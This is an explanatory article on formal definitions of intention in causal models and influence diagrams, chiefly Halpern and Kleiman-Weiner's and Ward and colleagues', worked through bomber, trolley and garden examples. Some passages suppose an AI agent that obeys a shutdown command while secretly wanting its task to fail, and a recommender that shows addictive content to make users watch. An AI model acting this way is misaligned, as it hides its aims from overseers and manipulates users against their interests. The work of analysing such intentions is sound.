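# Formal definitions of intention in structural causal models and influence diagrams

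## Intended and foreseen outcomes, and the models used to tell them apart

A formal definition of intention is a mathematical condition that separates the outcomes an agent meant to bring about from those it only foresaw. Philosophers and lawyers have long debated this distinction, mostly through examples involving bombs, poison and runaway trolleys. Researchers in artificial intelligence want to make it precise enough to apply to software, since concepts such as manipulation and blame depend on it. Two definitions have shaped their discussion. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the variables that an agent acts to affect, while *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from the particular outcomes that an agent intentionally causes.

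Suppose an AI agent is halfway through moving a company's files to a new server when its operator tells it to stop. The agent could ignore the command, but it stops, knowing that the job will stay undone because nobody else will finish it. The natural interpretation is that the agent intended to obey and only foresaw that the job would stay undone. But an agent that wanted the task to fail, and welcomed the command as an excuse, would have behaved in exactly the same way. Distinguishing the two agents therefore requires a definition of intention that depends on the reasons for an agent's behaviour, not just the behaviour itself.

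### Acting with an intention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three senses of "intention": intention for the future (I intend to finish this entry by the end of the month), intentional action (I am typing these words intentionally), and the intention with which someone acts (I am typing with the further intention of writing a sentence). Philosophers disagree about which of these is basic and whether the other two reduce to it.

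*Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) starts from plans for the future. People settle in advance on what they will do, which helps them coordinate their own activities and fit them to other people's. To play this role, a person's intentions must be consistent with each other and with the person's beliefs, whereas desires need not be. Someone who knows there is no time today both to play basketball and to finish a paper can rationally want to do both, but intending to do both would be a mistake.

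Bratman used this demand to show that doing something intentionally does not require intending to do it. In his example, a player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The player knows that the machines are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, but each is hard to hit, and trying for both raises the chance of hitting one. The player hits the first target through skill and in the way planned, so the hit was surely intentional. If that required an intention to hit the first target, then by symmetry the player also intended to hit the second, and so had two intentions that could not both succeed. Having both intentions would be irrational, but the player's strategy was sensible.

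In a simpler case, a worker is paid to pump water into a house, learns that the water is poisoned, and goes on pumping. According to the Stanford entry, the worker poisons the inhabitants intentionally without intending to. Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, explains why people ordinarily speak this way. If I cross a snowy lawn, I know that I will mark the snow, but it would be odd to say that I mark it intentionally. It stops being odd if there is a reason to leave the snow unmarked, because then somebody may ask me to justify what I did. On Duff's view, to call an effect intentional is to hold the agent answerable for it, so the label depends partly on what other people have reason to object to.

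Intentional action is a poor guide to what an agent was trying to achieve, so Ward and colleagues set it aside, along with plans for the future. They define only the intention with which an agent acts, which they tie to the agent's reasons for its choice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make a similar distinction. They ask whether the agent intended the action, which might have been an accident, and separately whether it intended a given outcome in performing it. The file-moving agent stopped on purpose, so the only dispute is whether it intended the outcome.

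### Two bombers

Bratman also supplied the standard illustration, in a 1987 passage that Di Nucci quotes at length in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*. Two pilots want to help win a war by weakening the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, killing the children inside and so terrorising the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that the bombs will also destroy the school next to it and kill the children. Strategic Bomber has worried greatly about this, but has concluded that the gain from destroying the plant outweighs the harm.

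Both pilots kill children and know beforehand that they will. Terror Bomber intends the deaths as a means to victory, while Strategic Bomber, it seems, only expects them. For Strategic Bomber, the deaths are a side effect, which is an outcome that the agent foresees and causes but does not intend. Bratman adds that Strategic Bomber may still kill the children intentionally, in the sense in which the worker at the pump intentionally poisons the household.

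By Duff's test, an effect is intended if the action would have failed, at least in part, had the effect not occurred. One of Duff's examples is the real case of a Mr Barrett, who exploded a bomb against a prison wall to free his Fenian friends and killed twelve people who lived nearby. By this test, he did not intend the deaths, because his action would have been just as successful without them, whereas it would have failed if the wall had stayed up. A court still convicted him of murder, and the law sometimes treats near-certain side effects as intended.

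The distinction between intended and foreseen harm matters morally because of the principle of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes this principle as sometimes permitting an agent to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good end, while forbidding the same harm as a means to that end. Lack of intention never excuses a harm by itself, since the good must also be worth the harm and the agent must try to keep the harm small.

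One can accept the distinction between intended and foreseen outcomes and still doubt the principle of double effect. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces a longer extract in which Bratman says he is interested in the psychology of the two pilots, not in the moral rule built on it. Similarly, the formal definitions of intention classify outcomes but do not determine whether the agent acted permissibly.

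Even as a matter of psychology, the line between intended and foreseen outcomes is harder to draw than the bomber cases suggest. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis*, considers a plausible criterion, on which an agent intends the expected consequences that explain why it acts and merely foresees the rest. Suppose someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into the path of a trolley to stop it from killing five people. Most people want to say that the pusher intends to harm the man. But the pusher acts because the man's body will stop the trolley, not because the man will be harmed, and would be glad if he were unhurt. The criterion therefore classes the harm as merely foreseen, just as it would if the pusher had only thrown a switch. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Causal models do not solve it, because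 the modeller still has to decide whether "the man blocks the trolley" and "the man is hurt" are one outcome or two.

### Variables, settings and interventions

A causal model provides a disciplined way to ask what would have happened if something had been different. A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from other variables and background factors. The model leaves the background factors unexplained, and they are its only source of chance, so once their values are fixed, the equations determine the values of all the other variables.

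A garden will do as an example. It comes from Hammond, Everitt, Richens and colleagues, in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, with small changes. The variables are Rain, Sprinkler and Green, each of which is 1 or 0. The only background factor is the weather, which is wet with probability 0.3 and dry with probability 0.7. The equations are:

- Rain = 1 if the weather is wet, and 0 otherwise.
- Sprinkler = 1 − Rain, so that the sprinkler runs exactly when it is dry.
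- Green = 1 if Rain = 1 or Sprinkler = 1, and 0 otherwise.

A setting, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call a context, assigns a value to every background factor. This garden has two settings, wet and dry. In the dry setting Rain is 0, so Sprinkler is 1, so Green is 1. In the wet setting Rain is 1, and the rain makes Green 1.

An intervention replaces a variable's equation, for instance with a fixed value, which can change the variables downstream. If someone disconnects the sprinkler, its equation becomes Sprinkler = 0, the other two equations stay the same, and the grass is green only in the wet setting, which has probability 0.3. An intervention does not affect upstream variables, so painting the grass green replaces the equation for Green but does not change the sprinkler or the weather.

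Settings also make it possible to reason about a particular day. Suppose you see the sprinkler running and the grass green, and you want to know whether the grass would have been green with the sprinkler off. Since the sprinkler runs only in dry weather, the probability of rain falls from 0.3 to 0. If you keep that dry setting and switch the sprinkler off by intervention, the grass is not green. For an arbitrary day, the probability of green grass with the sprinkler switched off is 0.3, but here you can infer the setting from what you saw.

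### Decisions, policies and expected utility

The garden example does not yet include an agent with goals. An influence diagram, a kind of graph that dates back to work by Howard and Matheson in the 1980s, adds one by sorting the variables into three kinds. The agent chooses the values of decision variables, utility variables measure how well things go for the agent, and chance variables are the rest. Arrows show which variables depend on which. An arrow into a decision is called an information link, and it shows what the agent can observe before it chooses.

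Decision analysts originally used influence diagrams to help people choose well. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use them to predict what a trained system will do, given its objective and environment. To do this, they combine influence diagrams with structural causal models in a structural causal influence model (SCIM), which Dawid first proposed in 2002. A SCIM is a structural causal model whose variables are divided into chance, decision and utility variables. Every variable has an equation except the decision. The agent supplies the missing equation by adopting a policy, a rule that gives its decision for each possible observation. With the policy added, the SCIM is an ordinary structural causal model, and interventions work as usual.

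In the garden example, the agent is Mr Jones, who controls the sprinkler and can see whether it is raining. We add a water bill, which the original example lacks. Bill is 1 if the sprinkler runs and 0 otherwise. Green grass adds 1 to his utility, and a bill subtracts 0.2. He has four policies because he can choose either of two actions for each of two observations. The expected utility of a policy is the sum of its utilities in each setting, weighted by the probability of that setting.

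| Policy | Chance of green grass | Chance of a bill | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water only when dry | 1 | 0.7 | 0.86 |
| Always water | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Never water | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Water only when it rains | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.24 |

The first policy is optimal. Without the information link, Mr Jones cannot see the weather, and only the second and third policies remain open to him. His best result drops to 0.80, so seeing the weather is worth 0.06 to him.

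Everitt and colleagues consider only problems with a single decision, as do Ward and colleagues. This can still include long tasks, because the single decision can be the choice of a whole policy.

### Whose model?

A SCIM can represent the world as it is or as the agent believes it to be. The first is better for many purposes. For example, an engineer who wants to know what a system is rewarded for in training should model the true environment.

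Identifying what an agent intends requires the agent's own model of the world, not just a model of the facts. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with an old philosophical example. Louis is driving to his uncle's house, planning to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill anyone by running over the pedestrian. The pedestrian's death and the uncle's death are the same event in a model of the facts, but they are separate variables in Louis's own model, where losing control of the car affects only the pedestrian's death.

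Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make their definitions relative to an agent's epistemic state, which consists of a probability distribution over the causal models and settings the agent considers possible, together with a utility function. They do not always use the agent's actual beliefs. For example, a doctor prescribes a drug, having been too lazy to read the literature that warns of danger to heart patients, and a heart patient dies. To judge blame, they would use the probabilities the doctor should have had. That substitution makes little sense for intention, because a warning the doctor never read cannot have been among the doctor's reasons.

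We can at least ask a person what they believe about cause and effect, but it is not obvious what a trained AI system's causal beliefs are, or whether it has any in a meaningful sense. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt) defines an AI agent's subjective model behaviourally, as the structural causal model that describes its choice of policy across different scenarios. Researchers can therefore study the model by experiment, but an observer who has seen the system in only a few scenarios may have several candidate models and no way to choose between them.

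### The guarantee test

Both definitions of intention use the same test, which can be called the guarantee test. An agent intends an outcome if some alternative action would be at least as good for the agent as the chosen one, were the outcome guaranteed under the alternative. Ward and colleagues give the example of Alice, who waters her plants. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she waters them intending to make them grow.

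The Mr Jones example gives the same result in numbers. He waters only when it is dry, for an expected utility of 0.86, and the alternative is never to water, which has an expected utility of 0.30. If an intervention on Green guarantees green grass on dry days, never watering gives him green grass all the time and no bill, for a utility of 1. This exceeds 0.86, so he intends the green grass. If the bill is guaranteed on dry days instead, never watering gives him brown grass and a bill in dry weather, and its expected utility falls to 0.16. Neither of the other two policies exceeds 0.80, so he does not intend the bill, although he causes it and knows that it will come.

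The definition classifies both bombers correctly. If the children were going to die anyway, and their deaths would terrorise the population, Terror Bomber would have no reason to fly, so he intends the deaths. Strategic Bomber would still have a reason to fly, because he wants to destroy the munitions plant, so he foresees the deaths without intending them.

The guarantee is an intervention, and it often describes a situation that could never happen in practice. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's model of the trolley problem, an agent may pull a lever that diverts a trolley from five people onto one. The variable A is 1 if the agent pulls the lever and 0 otherwise. The five die if A is 0 and the one dies if A is 1, so no action saves all six. Applying the test means working out how the agent would choose if the five were safe even with the lever untouched. Overriding the single equation that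 determines whether the five die creates this situation, which lets the test separate outcomes that the action always produces together.

Di Nucci raises a doubt that bears on any test of this kind, which is that the bomber story leaves open what the pilots believe. They could agree about everything. Both could think that destroying the plant would weaken the enemy and that killing the children would too, and both could know that neither can happen without the other. They would then have the same goal, so something else would have to explain the difference in their intentions. Bratman can answer that each pilot has adopted a different plan, since he takes plans to be states of mind distinct from beliefs and desires. The causal definitions can't give this answer, because they use only the agent's model, its utilities, what it does, and the alternatives with which its action is compared. If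 all of those match, the definitions assign the two pilots the same intentions. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to reject the whole approach. Its defenders can reply that two pilots who agree so completely are no longer the pair that Bratman described.

### A model of the shutdown case

A small SCIM is enough to model the agent that stops when told to. The model begins just after the stop command arrives, so the command is not a variable. The agent makes one decision, D, which is whether to comply or carry on. D determines S, which is 1 if the agent shuts down and 0 otherwise.

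S has arrows to two variables, T and V. T is task completion, which is 1 if the task gets done and 0 otherwise. V is defiance, which is 1 if the agent keeps running despite the command and 0 if it stops. The equations are T = 1 − S and V = 1 − S. The agent's utility depends on both variables, rising with T and falling with V. The agent complies when defiance would lower its utility more than finishing the task would raise it. "Task failure" will mean T = 0, where the task is left unfinished because the agent shut down.

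The model represents the agent's beliefs, including what it foresees. The agent knows that its task will fail if it stops, in the sense that its model contains the equation T = 1 − S. The model is deterministic, so the agent has no doubt about the result. There is no arrow between T and V. They always take the same value because both depend only on S, and only an intervention can change one without changing the other.

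## Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner: which variables an agent acts to affect

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention in two stages. They first define which variables an agent intends to affect, such as whether a patient survives, and then which values of those variables it intends to bring about, such as the patient's surviving. The first stage uses the guarantee test. The test was easy to apply to Mr Jones and his sprinkler, but a general definition also has to cover agents that act for several reasons at once and have many alternatives.

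### Probabilities, utilities and intended actions

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner write an agent's epistemic state as (Pr, K, u). K is the set of causal settings the agent considers possible, where each causal setting pairs a causal model with one setting of its background factors. Pr gives the probability of each causal setting before the agent acts, and u assigns a utility to each world. A world is a complete list of values for the variables that have equations. EU(a) is the expected utility of an action a.

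Definition 4.1 separates intended actions from accidents. An agent intended action a if it performed a, at least one other action was available, and no other action had a higher expected utility. Requiring an alternative excludes epileptic seizures. It also excludes a case from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which a climber could save himself by letting go of a rope that holds his companion, and the thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that the climber had no other option at that moment, so he did not intend the action. Whether someone acting at gunpoint intended the action depends on whether the modeller lists refusing, and dying, among the available actions. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021), which works from criminal law, also makes having alternatives a condition of intent.

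The condition on expected utility is more contentious. Someone who eats a third slice of cake while thinking it would be better to stop surely eats it on purpose. But if the person's utilities reflect that judgement, the action is not optimal, and Definition 4.1 classes it as unintended. Compagno (2024), in *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, objects that this approach assumes people maximise utility, when a theory of intention should start from what they actually do. A modeller could respond by inferring the utilities from the choice. Every action would then be optimal, but the utilities would no longer be independent evidence of what the agent wanted. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that real agents do not have complete probabilities and utilities, and suggest trying other decision rules, such as choosing the action whose worst result is least bad.

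### The inequality, clause by clause

Definition 4.4 specifies what it is to intend to affect some variables, O, by doing a. The agent's action is compared with the members of a reference set, REF(a), which contains alternative actions and never a itself. Let EU(a′, O′ from a) be the expected utility of doing a′ while an intervention holds every variable in O′ at the value it would have had under a. The agent intends to affect O if some set O′ that includes O meets two conditions:

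- (a) EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, O′ from a) for at least one a′ in REF(a).
- (b) No smaller part of O′ passes (a). For every strict subset O* of O′, EU(a) > EU(a′, O* from a) for every a′ in REF(a).

Clause (a) means that some alternative would be at least as good as a if the variables in O′ still took the values they would have under a. The left side is the utility the agent expects from a, and the right side is the utility it would expect from an alternative with O′ held at those values. Clause (b) means that O′ has no unnecessary variables, because leaving out any part of it would make a strictly better than every alternative. A set that meets both conditions is a minimal set, and the agent intends to affect every variable in it.

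The values "from a" can differ between causal settings, which matters when the result of an action is uncertain. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, with some numbers added, a doctor operates on a patient with lung cancer who will die without surgery and has a 60% chance of surviving with it. The patient's life is worth 10 to the doctor and the effort of operating reduces utility by 1, so EU(operate) is 5. If the doctor did not operate, but an intervention gave the patient whatever fate the operation would have brought (survival in some settings and death in others), the expected utility would be 6. This is higher than 5, so the doctor intends to affect whether the patient lives, even if the patient dies during the operation. We would not say that the doctor intended the death, so a further definition is needed for intending particular values.

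### The trolley in numbers

Suppose that the agent in the basic trolley case pulls the lever, sacrificing one person to save five, and that each death has a utility of −1. Pulling the lever has a utility of −1, and not pulling it has a utility of −5. Not pulling is the only alternative, so it is the only member of the reference set. The table shows the utility that not pulling would have if various outcomes of pulling were held fixed.

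| Outcomes held as they would be if the agent pulled | Utility of not pulling | At least −1? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | No |
| The five live | 0 | Yes |
| The one dies | −6 | No |
| The five live and the one dies | −1 | Yes |

If the five were going to live anyway, the agent would do better to leave the lever alone, since nobody would die. If the one were going to die anyway, leaving the lever alone would be even worse for the agent than before, since all six would die. The only minimal set therefore contains just the variable for whether the five die, so the agent does not intend to affect whether the one dies.

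The last row shows why the definition needs clause (b). Holding both outcomes fixed makes the two actions equally good, so the pair passes clause (a). The same happens in any model where the agent cares only about outcomes, because an alternative with all the same outcomes as action a is worth exactly as much. Without clause (b), the agent in such a model would intend every effect of its actions.

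The row that decides the case describes an impossible world, and Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, doubts that agents have utilities for such worlds. In Ashton's example, an owner blows up a plane for the insurance money. The guarantee test requires the utility of a payout without an explosion, and Ashton asks whether a utility function that supplies one has causal information hidden in it. In the trolley case, it is natural to value impossible worlds by counting deaths as before. But no choice the agent could face would reveal whether it values them this way, so the modeller has to assume that it does.

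### Louis's bomb

Louis plants a bomb under a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, Sibella's is worth nothing, and going to jail is worth −200. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not specify the risk of jail, but if Louis puts it at 10% when he plants the bomb, planting it has an expected value of 100 − 20 = 80. Doing nothing is worth 0. If Rufus were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100, which is more than 80, so Louis intends to affect whether Rufus dies. If Sibella were going to die anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0, so her death is a side effect. The two deaths together also pass clause (a), but Rufus's death passes alone, so clause (b) rules out the pair.

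Now suppose Louis wants both of them dead, and each death is worth 50. Planting the bomb is still worth 80. If only Rufus were sure to die, doing nothing would be worth 50, and Louis would plant the bomb to kill Sibella. If only Sibella were sure to die, he would plant it to kill Rufus. A definition that examined one outcome at a time would therefore imply that he intended neither death. If both deaths were guaranteed, however, doing nothing would be worth 100, and he would not plant the bomb. Since guaranteeing either death alone would not change his choice, the pair is a minimal set. This is why the definition allows O to be part of a larger set.

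The larger set is needed only because each death alone would be reason enough for Louis to act. If the risk of jail rises to 40%, the expected loss is 80 and planting the bomb is worth 20. Neither death alone would then justify the risk. If Rufus's death were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 50, which is more than the 20 from planting the bomb, and the same holds for Sibella's death. Each death therefore forms a minimal set by itself. Louis intends both deaths at either level of risk, which is the right result.

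### Which alternatives count

An earlier influence-diagram model by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared an agent's action with every other available action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner introduced the reference set because that comparison sometimes gives the wrong answer. In their example, a philanthropist named Daniel values each school and each clinic at 1. Program 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, program 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, and each has an overhead of 1. Daniel chooses program 1, which is worth 8 to him after overhead.

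| Outcomes held as they would be under program 1 | Utility of program 2 | Utility of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| 5 schools | 9 | 5 |
| 4 clinics | 5 | 4 |
| 5 schools and 4 clinics | 8 | 9 |

If the reference set contains both alternatives, the schools pass alone, because Daniel would switch to program 2 if 5 schools were guaranteed. The clinics do not pass alone, and clause (b) excludes the pair, so Daniel intends to support the schools but not the clinics, although he cares about them equally. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, neither outcome reaches 8 alone but the pair reaches 9, so he intends to support both.

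A choice between jobs works similarly. Two jobs each pay $1,000, but one would impress the agent's girlfriend and the other would please his parents. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend 3 and pleasing his parents 2, and working costs 1. He takes the job that impresses his girlfriend, which is worth 7 in total. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, because not working would be worth at least 7 if it also brought him both results, but not if it brought him only one. Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her, since he would have earned the money either way.

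Leaving alternatives out of the reference set can also hide an intention. An agent could save Tom and Jim but ruin a pair of shoes, or save George and keep the shoes clean. Each life is worth 10, the shoes are worth 10.5, and any rescue subtracts 1. Saving George is worth 9, and saving Tom and Jim is worth 8.5. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, the agent intends to save George but does not intend to keep the shoes clean. If the set also contains saving Tom and Jim, the agent intends both, because saving two people would be worth 19 if the shoes stayed clean regardless.

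Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner anticipate the objection that modellers can get the answer they want by choosing the reference set. They reply that there are principled reasons to restrict the set. It may be impractical to compare every possible action, and people often compare what they are doing with doing nothing or with what others expect of them. The set might also include whatever society regards as the moral choice, which is Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's justification for adding the rescue of Tom and Jim. They concede that the right set will not always be obvious and that people may disagree about it.

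This supports having a reference set more than it supports any particular choice of one. In their examples, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start with the intuitive answer and look for a set that produces it, and no single rule for choosing the set produces all the intuitive answers. Comparing the action with doing nothing gives the right answer for Daniel but not for the shoes, while comparing it with every alternative fixes the shoes but fails for the clinics. What society considers moral also seems irrelevant to why this agent picked George, because it is a fact about the onlookers.

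The jobs example suggests a stronger defence. "Why did you take that job?" can mean "why work at all?" or "why not the other one?", and the answers differ. If the reference set makes the question explicit, the two results do not conflict, but a claim about what an agent intends is incomplete until it specifies the alternatives. When there are only two actions, the reference set can only contain the other action, as in the trolley example or when an agent must either comply with a shutdown command or carry on.

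### What happens when there is a tie

Suppose the trolley threatens one person instead of five, so one person dies whether or not the agent pulls the lever. Both actions have a utility of −1, and the agent pulls the lever. Not pulling is as good as pulling even with no outcome held fixed, so the empty set satisfies clause (a). The empty set is a proper subset of every other set, so no other set can satisfy clause (b). By Definition 4.4, the agent pulled the lever without intending to affect anything.

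The agent intends to affect nothing whenever a member of the reference set is at least as good as the chosen action a. This is why a cannot belong to its own reference set, since it would always tie with itself. An agent that chooses badly by its own standards therefore also intends to affect nothing, provided that the better option is in the reference set.

The result is defensible in the two-action case. The agent's utilities give it no reason to pull the lever rather than leave it alone, so no outcome explains its choice. But suppose a thirsty person picks one of two identical bottles of water. Quenching the thirst has utility 10 and opening a bottle has utility −1, so choosing either bottle has a total utility of 9, while not drinking has utility 0. If the other bottle is in the reference set, the definition implies that the person drinks without intending to quench their thirst, which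 is absurd. Removing the other bottle from the set solves the problem, but gives critics of reference sets another example.

The same feature appears in a case from Ward and colleagues, whose definition keeps the reference set and the "at least as good" comparison. A recommender system scores 1 if a user watches what it shows and 0 otherwise. The user watches anything addictive and anything that matches their taste, which is equally likely to be for comedy or drama. The system observes the user's taste, so it can guarantee a score of 1 either by matching it or by showing addictive content. Ward and colleagues conclude that a system that shows addictive content intends the user to watch, because if the user were certain to watch, any other policy would be just as good. This is right if the alternative policy is to always show comedy, which scores 0.5 on average. But if the reference set includes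 the taste-matching policy, the empty set satisfies the definition and the system intends nothing.

In the version of Definition 4.4 that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner published in the conference proceedings, clause (a) has < where the full version has ≤, so an alternative has to become better than the chosen action, not merely as good. This gives the right result for the thirsty person. The empty set fails because the other bottle is no better than the chosen one, while not drinking with the thirst already quenched is worth 10, more than the 9 from drinking. But if opening a bottle takes no effort, drinking is also worth 10. Not drinking can then never be strictly better, so the person intends nothing, as in the full version. Keeping the weak inequality and banning the empty set would not help either, because when two options tie, a set containing only an irrelevant variable also passes.

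Exact ties are unlikely if utilities can be any real number, but they are common in small models with round numbers. They also occur by design in agents built to be indifferent between two options.

### Taking the outcome away

An older test is whether the agent would still act if the outcome did not follow, rather than if it were guaranteed. Compagno applies this removal test to smoking. People would stop if cigarettes no longer gave them pleasure, but not if cigarettes no longer damaged their lungs, so they smoke for the pleasure, not the damage. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from an informal idea that covers both tests: the agent would not have acted if the action had made no difference to the outcome. In their example, a bomb might make no difference to whether Rufus dies because he is about to have a fatal heart attack or because he is wearing a bomb-proof vest. The vest corresponds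 to the removal test and the heart attack to the guarantee test, and their formal definition includes only the guarantee test.

In simple cases, it does not matter whether the test removes the outcome or guarantees it. Suppose that an outcome is worth v to the agent, and that everything else about the action is worth c compared with the only alternative. If the outcome is removed, acting is worth c and the alternative is worth 0. If the outcome is guaranteed, acting is worth v + c and the alternative is worth v. Acting is worth c more than the alternative in both cases, so the agent loses its reason to act if c is negative. The removal test therefore has the same difficulty when Louis wants two people dead and runs little risk of jail. If Rufus wears the vest, Louis will still plant the bomb to kill Sibella.

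The tests can disagree when one outcome is a backup for another. For example, someone who needs a lift sends two friends a message, and both turn up. The lift has a utility of 10 and sending the message has a utility of −1. The person would still have sent the message if only one friend had been going to respond, so by the removal test they did not intend either friend to come. But they would not have needed to send it if one friend had been coming anyway, so by the guarantee test they intended each friend to come. The guarantee test seems right here, since the person sent the message to get friends to come.

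Kamm (2025), in *Intention and Genocide*, gives a more careful version of the removal test, based on the agent's reasons and not just its decision. The test is whether the outcome's not occurring would give the agent at least some reason not to act, or to act differently. An agent may have such a reason and still go ahead because of its other reasons. This handles Louis without larger sets, since the vest gives him some reason to call off the plan. However, an observer has to know the agent's reasons, and Kamm notes that a state's reasons are rarely visible except through its actions. A utility function would reveal them, but if every positive utility counts as a reason, the test implies that the agent intends every effect it welcomes.

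Kamm also gives a counterexample to the removal test. In it, bombing a military facility will kill civilians, and the community will fail to rebuild the facility quickly only because it is grieving for them. If nobody were going to die, bombing would be pointless. Kamm thinks the attackers act because the deaths will occur, but not in order to cause them.

Definition 4.4 does not avoid the problem. Suppose a lasting loss of the facility is worth 10 to the attackers, the mission −1 and the deaths −2, so that bombing is worth 7. Not bombing is worth −2 if only the deaths are guaranteed, 0 if only the destruction of the facility is guaranteed, because the community rebuilds it, and 8 if both are guaranteed. Only the last value exceeds 7, so the destruction and the deaths form a minimal set, and the attackers intend to affect whether the civilians die.

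To show that the attackers do not intend the deaths, Kamm imagines that the bombs destroy the facility but spare the civilians. If the attackers would not then kill the civilians in some other easy and undetectable way, they never intended the deaths. But attackers with the utilities above would kill them, because they would gain 10 and lose 2. Attackers who refused would have to object to killing as a means, not just to the deaths. So modeling Kamm's attackers requires a different utility function, and perhaps a variable that records how the civilians died.

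Under Duff's test of failure, an effect is intended if the action would have at least partly failed without it. Duff applies the test to a traveller who is desperate to leave London and boards the first available plane, knowing that it is going to Manchester, a place he dislikes. If the plane lands at Luton instead, his action has not failed, so he did not intend to go to Manchester. The test also handles Louis's case directly, because partial failure is enough. If Rufus survives in his vest, the plan has partly failed even though Sibella is dead. However, judging whether an action failed requires already knowing its aim, which makes the test hard to apply to a machine.

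The largest disagreement with Definition 4.4 concerns side effects that the agent likes. Duff allows that people may want an effect without acting to bring it about, and gives the example of someone who opens a factory where labour is cheap, knowing that it will help the local unemployed. Suppose that the cheap labour is worth 10 to the owner, the help to the unemployed is worth 2, and opening the factory costs 4, so opening is worth 8 in total. If the savings were guaranteed, not opening would be worth 10, so the savings form a minimal set and the help is a side effect. Now reduce the cost to 1, so that opening is worth 11. Guaranteeing either the savings or the help alone no longer makes not opening at least as good as opening, but guaranteeing both does, because not opening is then worth 12. Under the definition, the owner now intends to help the unemployed, although only the cost of opening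 has changed.

In general, when an action has two separate benefits, the side benefit counts as intended if it alone would have outweighed the downsides of acting, or if the main benefit alone would not have. An owner who would have opened the factory just to help the unemployed has a sufficient reason to open it, as a defender can point out, but may still act on a different reason. When an action has almost no downsides, Definition 4.4 doesn't distinguish having a sufficient reason from acting on it.

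### Searching for minimal sets

Checking whether one set of variables passes clause (a) is easy, but there may be many sets to check. For example, a model with 30 variables has over a billion. Establishing an intention requires finding a set that passes and showing that all of its strict subsets fail. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that deciding whether an agent intends to bring about an outcome is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The problem would then be among the hardest at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above NP, and intractable in general.

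To reduce the work, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest considering only sets of at most k variables, for some small k, because an agent's utility usually depends on only a few outcomes. The work then grows as a polynomial of degree k in the number of variables. With 30 variables and k = 3, there are 4,526 sets to check, including the empty one.

The limit on set size can change the result. Suppose an agent has five separate aims, each of which would justify its action alone. If four were guaranteed, the fifth would still give the agent a reason to act, so the only minimal set contains all five. A search limited to sets of at most three would find nothing, and the agent would appear to have no intention.

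## Ward, Everitt and colleagues: which outcomes an agent intentionally causes

Definition 4.4 identifies the variables an agent intends to affect, but a definition of intention also has to distinguish between the values of a variable. For example, the doctor who operates on the cancer patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, and the definition has to distinguish survival from death, which are two values of that variable.

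Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fill the gap with a second definition, which selects the best value of the variable. Ward and colleagues argue that this definition selects the wrong outcomes, and they revise the guarantee test to apply to particular outcomes in particular settings.

### The best possible value

Under Definition 4.8, an agent intends to bring about a value of a variable by doing a if three conditions hold:

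- (a) The agent intends to affect the variable by doing a.
- (b) The agent considers the value a possible result of a.
- (c) No other value that the agent considers a possible result of a has a higher expected utility.

Clause (c) can be checked by fixing the variable at each possible value in turn and calculating the expected utility. In the earlier example, the doctor assigned a utility of 10 to the patient's survival and −1 to the effort of operating. Fixing survival gives 9 and fixing death gives −1, so the doctor intends to bring about survival and does not intend to bring about death. This remains true if the patient dies, because the definition depends only on what the doctor believed and wanted beforehand.

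Clause (b) requires only that the value be possible, so an agent can intend an unlikely outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner are uneasy about this. Someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the $5,000,000 jackpot, but it sounds strange to say that they intend to win it, or that a doctor intends to cure a patient whose chance of complete remission is 30%. Ashton reaches the opposite conclusion from criminal law. If an assassin shoots from so far away that a hit is unlikely, but the bullet kills the target, Ashton holds that the assassin directly intended the death, since otherwise people could attempt unlikely murders with impunity. The lottery example is mainly about how English speakers use the word "intend", so a definition meant for assigning responsibility has more reason to agree with Ashton.

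Clause (c) causes more trouble because it requires the best possible outcome. Ashton calls this "quite extreme", since an agent may act for the sake of an outcome that is merely good. Suppose the operation has a 60% chance of a long remission, worth 10, and a 1% chance of a complete cure, worth 20. Otherwise the patient dies, and without surgery the patient is certain to die. The remission contributes 6 to the expected utility of operating and the cure contributes 0.2. But the cure is the best possible outcome, so under Definition 4.8 the doctor intends to bring about the cure and not the remission. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner partly anticipate this problem, suggesting that if we talk about what agents hope for, we might include all reasonably good outcomes.

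### The user who falls asleep

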